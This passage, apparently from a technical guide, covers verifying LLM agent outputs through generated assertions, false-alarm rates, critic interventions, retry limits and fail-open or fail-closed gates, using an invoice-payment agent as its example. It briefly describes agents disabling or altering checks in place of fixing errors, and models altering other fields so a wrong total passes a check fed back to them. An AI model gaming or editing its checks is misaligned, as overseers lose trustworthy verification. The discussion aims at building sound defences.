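EvalGen uses a person's grades as the final check on assertions written by a model. But Shankar and colleagues observed nine practitioners using it and found that grading outputs changed the criteria the practitioners were grading by. Some went back and revised earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can set all the criteria before looking at outputs. All nine practitioners worked on the same supplied task, so the study doesn't establish how common drift is.

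Drift in a grader's criteria can make an assertion's measured coverage meaningless. Suppose someone grades an agent's 100 payment queries to suppliers and marks ten as bad, and an assertion catches eight of them. While reading, the grader decides that every query must state the invoice number, which makes another five bad. If the assertion catches none of these five, its coverage falls from 80% to 53%, even though the assertion and the queries are the same.

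Whether a fixed standard exists depends on the task. The total printed on an invoice is fixed, so a person who changes a grade for it is correcting a mistake. But a company may not know how friendly a payment query should be until someone has read a few. Many cases fall in between. For example, a developer may not consider whether the agent should copy or report a supplier's arithmetic mistake until an invoice with one arrives. In such cases the company can still validate a check, but only against a particular version of its criteria. When the criteria change, it has to regrade the old sample and measure the check's accuracy again.

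### Empty checks and shared misreadings

A model that is given an output and asked to write an assertion for it may write one that the output already satisfies. Given the record from error (e), for example, it may write the sum rule, which that record satisfies despite the error.

Other checks can never fail, or fail only in cases that don't matter. The search for the word "unrelated" is close to this, as is an assertion that runs only if a field has a value when the likely error is a missing field.

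A faulty assertion is hardest to notice when the model that wrote it misread the policy in the same way as the worker model. If both models take "approved by the department" to mean any department, the agent will make the mistake and the assertion will still pass. Using a different model to write the assertion may not help much, since different models' errors are correlated.

Rules can omit part of a policy, even in carefully prepared examples. Kamath and colleagues discuss a policy that allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their rule checks whether the refund method is the original one or has an identifier containing `gift_card`. It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, although the refund tool may do so.

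### Testing one generated rule

Suppose the company's policy contains this sentence: "The gross total may differ from the purchase order by at most 2% or 20, whichever is smaller." A model writes:

```
def total_matches_order(record, order):
    if record.gross and order.total:
        limit = max(0.02 * order.total, 20)
        return abs(record.gross - order.total) <= limit
    return True
```

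The model's code, which is short and looks reasonable, uses `max` where the policy needs `min`. On the example order of 1,860, it therefore allows a difference of 37.20 instead of 20. It also accepts a record with no total.

A model that writes a rule should receive the policy and the field names, but none of the records the rule will judge. This prevents it from fitting the rule to a wrong record. However, Leveson and colleagues found that checks based on the specification alone were less effective than those checks combined with ones based on the code. A company can use both by finalizing the rules derived from the policy before anyone looks at the code for more. Hiding the record would not have prevented either mistake here, because the model misread the policy itself.

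**Try known good and known bad cases.** Someone who has read the policy, but not the code, decides what the rule should do with each total:

| Gross total | Policy | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,860 | Accept | Accept |
| 1,875 | Accept | Accept |
| 1,680, error (b) | Reject | Reject |
| 1,740, error (e) | Reject | Reject |
| 1,890 | Reject | **Accept** |
| Missing | Reject | **Accept** |

The rule handles the first four cases correctly, and a hurried developer might stop testing there. The case of 1,890 reveals the misreading because it lies between the two limits. If the model had labelled the cases from its own code, it would have marked 1,890 as acceptable. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a larger version of this step. Security engineers wrote reference policies to compare with the generated ones, and models were tested on 100 inputs with known correct outputs to see how well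 they enforced the policies.

**Insert deliberate errors.** The developer corrects both mistakes, then alters the total in a correct record in every way that changes one digit or swaps two neighbours, and finally deletes it:

| Inserted error | Number | Caught by the first version | Caught after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands or hundreds digit wrong | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Tens digit wrong | 9 | 3 | 5 |
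| Last digit wrong | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbouring digits swapped | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total missing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **All** | **40** | **24 (60%)** | **27 (67.5%)** |

The 13 errors that still escape all differ from the order by 20 or less, so the policy permits them. The sum rule catches all 13, so the developer doesn't need a stricter limit. The 67.5% figure applies only to these inserted errors.

The developer can also check the test cases by deliberately introducing errors into the rule. If the developer changes `min` back to `max` and every case still passes, the cases don't cover that part of the rule. The first four cases above would still pass after this change. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends such mutation tests for future policy rules, along with independently written scenarios.

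Precision is best computed separately for each check, because an average over all checks could hide a very bad one, such as the baggage gate that was right in only 5% of its rejections. Suppose the corrected rule rejects 12 of 500 past invoices that an accountant has already examined, and nine of those 12 invoices were wrong. Its precision is 75%. The three false alarms come from orders that the company amended by telephone without updating the stored total, so the remedy is to update the orders rather than loosen the rule.

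### Code assertions compared with a model as judge

Some designers prefer to have a model write the assertions once instead of having it judge every output. A person can read the code and test it before use, and the same record always gets the same verdict. Confident wording in an agent's reply, which misled the judges of false success, has no effect on a rule that compares two amounts. Running the rule takes almost no compute, whereas a judge uses tokens for every decision.

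The argument is strong for the invoice's amounts, but it depends on someone reading and testing the code, which may not happen with 50 assertions. Some generated assertions also call a model. One of SPADE's examples uses a model to check whether the cast members named in a film recommendation are accurate. This is a model judge inside a Python function, so its results can vary in the same way.

*ToolGuardian* warns that determinism "is not the same as correctness". A faulty rule makes the same mistake every time, so a wrong limit can affect every invoice from one supplier. Such a mistake is easier to find and fix than an LLM judge's occasional error, but it can do more damage before anyone notices it.

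Code is also a poor substitute for a model judge when the criterion concerns meaning. A judge can at least attempt to assess whether a payment query is polite, while a word search only checks for particular words. The evidence on judges is mixed, but in *ToolGuardian*'s tests, an open-source reasoning model gave encouraging results as a policy evaluator when it received organised facts, explicit policy guidance and a fixed answer format.

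A tested code assertion is safer for checking amounts, identifiers and limits, while a judge is usually better for tone or relevance, provided the company has measured its coverage and false alarms on graded examples. The judge needs to be measured again when its provider changes the model, and the code needs to be retested when the policy, fields or tools change. For example, if the company raises a limit from 20 to 50, an assertion written for the old limit will keep enforcing 20 until someone updates it.

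## How strict checks should be

False alarms accumulate as a company adds checks. Suppose an invoice record passes through 20 checks, and each rejects 1% of correct records, independently of the others. A correct record then passes all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the checks together reject about 18% of correct records. If they all rejected the same records, the total would be only 1%. To keep the total below 2% with independent checks, each can reject no more than about one correct record in a thousand.

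False alarms also add up over long runs. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and each goes through a gate with a 1% false alarm rate, about 40% of correct runs will have at least one false alarm.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose 5% of 2,000 records are wrong, and a check catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest:

| | Wrong records | Correct records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 80 | 95 | 175 |
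| Accepted | 20 | 1,805 | 1,825 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 80 of the 175 alarms are right, a precision of 46%. The check is much better at recognising correct records than this suggests, but correct records outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so even a low error rate on them produces many false alarms. If the company switches to a better model and only 1% of records are wrong, the same check raises 16 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Its precision falls to 14%, which can make a previously useful check a nuisance.

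Reviewers learn that most of these alarms are false and may start approving them without looking. If a reviewer does this for half of the alarms, the check and the reviewer together catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. The delays continue, and the company's records show that a person approved every payment.

Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to about 1% would raise the precision in the table to 80%. But some false alarms may be unavoidable, since some genuine invoices break the arithmetic rules.

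### When stepping in makes things worse

An alarm also has to lead to a useful response. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues studied this in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) with a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the run will fail. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

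They ran the same tasks with and without the critic and compared the outcomes using three rates:

- p, the share of tasks that fail without the critic
- r, the recovery rate: the share of those failures that succeed with it
- d, the disruption rate: the share of the original successes that fail with it.

The effect on the success rate follows directly:

```
change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d
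```

The change is positive if p × r > (1 − p) × d, or equivalently, if p > d / (r + d). Stepping in therefore helps only if the agent fails often enough without help.

In a pilot on 50 tasks for a simulated household robot, the agent failed 89% of tasks without the critic (p). The critic turned 12% of those failures into successes (r) and 56% of the successes into failures (d). At these rates, the critic helps only if the agent's failure rate is above 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, which it was. The predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The best method in the pilot gained 4.7 points, and the best in the full test of 202 tasks gained 2.8. The estimate of d is rough, because only five or six of the 50 tasks succeed in a typical round without the critic.

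On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the accuracy of the model MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% on its own to 38% with the critic. Yet the critic was good at ranking failed runs as riskier than successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.94 overall and 0.90 for this model.

Many answers were lost because the agent never submitted one. The share of questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1% because repeated interruptions used up its permitted steps. All the disruptions on HotPotQA came from interrupting an agent that would otherwise have answered correctly almost at once. In one run with another model, the agent had the right name at the first step, but it was still searching after three interventions and never submitted an answer.

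A critic can also have a high AUROC with little information about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks, one that an agent solves nine times in ten and one that it solves once in ten. A predictor that always rates the second task as riskier has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but it can't tell which run of either task will fail.

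In tests among runs of the same task by the same agent, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55, little better than guessing. Stopping runs early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93.

### From a critic to an exact check

The formula holds for any kind of check because it uses only counts of outcomes. An exact check changes the disruption rate, d. If the check tests the complete answer at the end of a run, every successful run passes, so d is zero. The threshold is then also zero, and stepping in helps whenever it recovers any failures.

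An exact check can still do harm in the middle of a run. The value it rejects is wrong, but the agent might have corrected it a step later, and the interruption may send the agent down a worse path. With the model Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues found that success fell from 57% to 51% when a critic interrupted the agent, and to 49% when the interruptions were random but equally frequent. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, whatever the reason.

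They also estimated what a perfect critic could achieve by counting only interventions on runs that failed without one. Success rose by 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11. For the invoice agent, this is a reason to let the model finish a draft record before checking it, rather than interrupting it at each field.

A gate in front of a payment is different, because the agent can't take the payment back. The formula counts a wrong payment and a blocked payment as equal failures. A gate that never helps the agent finish its task has a recovery rate of zero, so it looks useless by this measure even if it prevents every payment to the wrong supplier. *The Intervention Paradox* is strong evidence against interrupting a capable agent when an error is only suspected, but much weaker evidence against blocking an irreversible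 action that breaks a known rule.

### Retrying until the check accepts

The most common response to a rejected output is to ask the model again. Suppose each attempt at reading an invoice is correct and accepted with probability 0.80, wrong and accepted with probability 0.05, and otherwise rejected. On a hard invoice, such as a blurred scan, the probability of a correct, accepted reading is 0.20 and that of a wrong, accepted reading is 0.10.

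| Attempts allowed | Normal: correct | Wrong | Visible failure | Hard: correct | Wrong | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 5.8% | 2.3% | 34.0% | 17.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 34.3% |
| No limit | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

Retrying is worthwhile for normal invoices because it delivers 14 more correct records per 100 invoices and less than one additional wrong record. But retrying a hard invoice without a limit delivers a wrong record a third of the time and eliminates the visible failures that would have sent the invoice to a person.

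Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. If each attempt has probability a of being correct and accepted, and probability b of being wrong and accepted, then retrying until acceptance delivers a wrong result with probability b / (a + b) and takes 1 / (a + b) attempts on average. Allowing more attempts doesn't lower the probability of a wrong result, which falls only if the check accepts fewer wrong outputs or the model produces fewer.

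The result assumes that attempts are independent and that the probabilities stay the same across attempts. In practice, the probabilities depend on the item. When Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic steps, the rate of wrong answers varied too much from one point to another for a single average to fit.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that an average success rate can greatly overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model, solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. LLM judges can also make the same mistakes as each other. On another set of problems, a third of the wrong answers were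 judged correct by at least six of eight LLM judges.

### When to stop retrying

A mixture of easy and hard items explains why a harness should limit retries. Suppose 90 of every 100 invoices are normal and 10 are hard, with the probabilities above. Each round of retries clears most of the normal ones, so the hard ones make up more and more of what remains:

| Attempt | Hard invoices among those left | Correct records accepted for each wrong one |
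|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5 |
| 2 | 34% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 92% | 2.6 |

If a wrong record costs the company five times as much as a correct one saves, the third attempt loses money, so the harness should stop after two attempts and pass the invoice to a person. It should also store the number of attempts with each record, because an accountant who samples accepted records will find more errors among those that needed a retry.

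*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same pattern in model-written programs checked by unit tests. Even ignoring the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong programs carried a penalty. For weak models and a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

Ideally, a harness would retry only when the model has had a bad run, and otherwise call a person or a stronger model. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, looked for failure predictors that could make this distinction for coding agents. In a small study of two older models that attempted each task several times, chance differences between runs explained 42% of the variation in outcomes. But the scores of the predictors they tested mostly reflected task difficulty and which model was running. These predictors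 therefore tend to flag the failures that a retry is least likely to fix.

If the agent can undo its steps, the harness can also choose how often to check. Checking each step costs extra calls, while checking rarely means repeating more work after an error. Zhao and colleagues derive the expected cost for a chain of n steps with a perfect check every k steps, where ε is the chance of an error in each step and c is the price of a check in model calls:

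```
cost = (n / k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k
```

With 16 steps, a 4.9% error rate per step and each check counted as one call, a run takes about 34 calls when every step is checked, about 38 when only the end is checked, and about 24 when checks come every four steps. Measurements with GPT-6 Astra also gave about 24 calls for checking every four steps.

### Feedback that helps the model pass

Many harnesses give the model the reason its output failed. This can make a retry more useful, but it means the attempts are no longer independent, and the model may revise its output to pass the check without correcting the error.

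Suppose the harness responds to error (b), the gross total of 1,680, by telling the model that the net total plus tax must equal the gross total. The model may reread the page and write 1,860. Or it may keep 1,680 and change the first item to 1,050, the net total to 1,400 and the tax to 280. All the sums would then be correct, so the sum rule would no longer catch the error. The feedback from replayed ledger entries had a similar effect, making models worse at reporting contradictory documents.

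A harness can reduce this risk by leaving one check out of its messages. For example, it can report that a sum is wrong without revealing that it also compares the total with the purchase order. If a record passes the first check after a retry but fails the hidden one, a person should review it.

Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, built retries with feedback into DSPy, a framework for writing programs that consist of several model calls. They defined two kinds of assertion:

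| | `Assert` (hard) | `Suggest` (soft) |
|---|---|---|
| When the condition fails | Retry with the earlier output and an error message in the prompt | The same |
| When the retries run out | Raise an exception and halt | Log a warning and continue |

For an invoice, the sum rule could be an `Assert` and a preferred date format a `Suggest`.

They tested mainly soft assertions, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the model wrote quiz questions, retries raised the share of valid JSON from 37.6% to 98.8%, and the share of questions that met all the requirements from 30.5% to 70.5%. The results for short social media posts were less encouraging:

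| Share of posts | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| No hashtags, as the rule required | 19.8% | 67.6% |
| Contains the correct answer | 46.0% | 41.0% |
| Faithful to the source | 79.0% | 70.4% |
| Overall quality score | 30.5% | 30.6% |

The posts obeyed the hashtag rule much more often but became less accurate. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the rules conflicted and that retrying to satisfy one undid the effect of another. A team that measured only how often its assertions passed would have counted this as a success.

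As of version 2.6, DSPy has replaced both constructs with `BestOfN` and `Refine`, according to its *Output Refinement*. The replacements run a step up to N times and score each result with a function the developer writes. They return the first result that reaches a threshold, or the best-scoring one if none does.

This makes the soft behaviour the default. If all three attempts at an invoice break the sum rule, the program still receives a record in the same form as one that passed. A developer who wants a hard assertion has to test the returned record again and raise an exception if it fails. `Refine` also gives a model the scoring function's code and has it write hints for the next attempt. The hints should help when the code matches what the developer wants, but the code also shows the model which errors the check misses.

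### Checks that nobody runs

Some checks in the code never run in production. Python skips every `assert` statement when someone runs the program with the `-O` option, so it would silently skip a payment gate written as an `assert`. Programmers originally removed such checks to save time and memory, but that is a weak reason in an agent, where comparing two amounts takes far less time than the model call before it. A gate should be an ordinary condition that raises an exception, which no such option removes.

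In *Hints on Programming Language Design* (1973), Hoare called it absurd to check a program carefully during testing, when nobody relies on the results, and then remove the checks when a wrong result could be disastrous. He compared this to a sailor who wears a lifejacket on dry land and takes it off at sea. In a 1980 lecture, he recalled asking his customers whether they wanted an option to switch off array bounds checks. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often those checks caught errors in production.

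Agents sometimes alter or disable a check instead of fixing the error it reports, so the harness should keep its checks where the agent cannot edit them.

### Ariane 5

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows what can go wrong when a program stops at an error and nothing can take over. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's position and movement. Both units ran the same software, taken largely from Ariane 4.

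1. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a value related to horizontal speed became too large to convert to an integer. Ariane 5 built up this speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. The conversion had no protection, so it raised an exception. The engineers had protected four of seven such values and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload.
3. The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception. The backup unit stopped first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
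4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist.
5. The rocket broke up and exploded.

Neither unit had a hardware fault, and the code that failed had no purpose after lift-off. Halting could not help against a design error that both units shared. It would have made sense for a random hardware fault, since the backup would probably have kept working. A silent failure followed when the main computer processed an error report as a measurement, much as the model in Wu's study treated an error page as news.

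The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors always send their best estimate, and that engineers consider confining exceptions to the task in which they occur. It also criticised the gaps in testing and the unprotected conversion, so the accident doesn't justify having fewer checks. For the invoice agent, confining an exception means that an unreadable invoice stops its own payment but not the rest of the queue.

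### Failing open and failing closed

A check can also break, for example because the database it reads is unreachable. A check that fails open then allows the action, and one that fails closed blocks it. The gates in Reddy and colleagues' harness failed open when they crashed, and so did most paths through Gemini CLI's policy check.

Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments a year and its payment records are unreachable for 1% of them. Failing closed delays 100 payments. If 2% of the agent's payment calls are repeats, failing open lets through about two double payments. The number of double payments could be higher, because the network problem that makes the records unreachable may also delay the bank's confirmations, causing more repeats.

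A system can fail closed only if it has a safe state to wait in. An unpaid invoice can usually sit in a queue until the database is working again, but a rocket in flight has to keep steering. When waiting is dangerous, the designer needs a fallback action that works without the failed part.

### Choosing a response

The response to an alarm should depend on how hard the action is to reverse, how often the alarm is right and what a delay costs. Let L be the loss if a wrong action goes through, W the cost of delaying a correct one, h the cost of having a person review an alarm, and π the check's precision. Holding the action costs h every time, plus W when the alarm is false. Letting it proceed costs L when the alarm is right. If the reviewer always finds the error, holding is cheaper when:

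```
π > (W + h) / (L + W)
```

Reversibility enters through L, which is small if someone can easily undo the action. Some invented costs, with h = 5, show how much the threshold varies:

| Action | L | W | Hold if precision exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1,860, due in two weeks | 1,860 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Pay 1,860, or the supplier stops deliveries tomorrow | 1,860 | 5,000 | 73% |
| Post a ledger entry that an accountant can reverse | 10 | 1 | 55% |
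| Choose an expense category, corrected monthly | 4 | 1 | Never |

The check with 46% precision should hold the first payment. It should not delay the second payment until the next day, though a phone call now would cost less than either mistake. A warning is enough for the ledger entry unless the alarm comes from a more precise check. An exact check would justify holding the entry, and the harness could retry once before asking a person. This resembles the earlier distinction between withholding a result that fails an exact check and only warning about one that fails a learned check.

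The company should repair a gate as imprecise as the baggage gate before relying on it, even though that gate's precision of 5% is above the 1.3% threshold. The threshold calculation assumes that the reviewer reads every alarm carefully, which is unlikely when 19 out of 20 are false.

The same threshold can determine whether a check should fail open (allow the action) or fail closed (block it). When the check returns no verdict, the harness can use only the agent's overall error rate. If that rate is 2%, the harness should hold the first payment until the check works again, but post the ledger entry without checking it.
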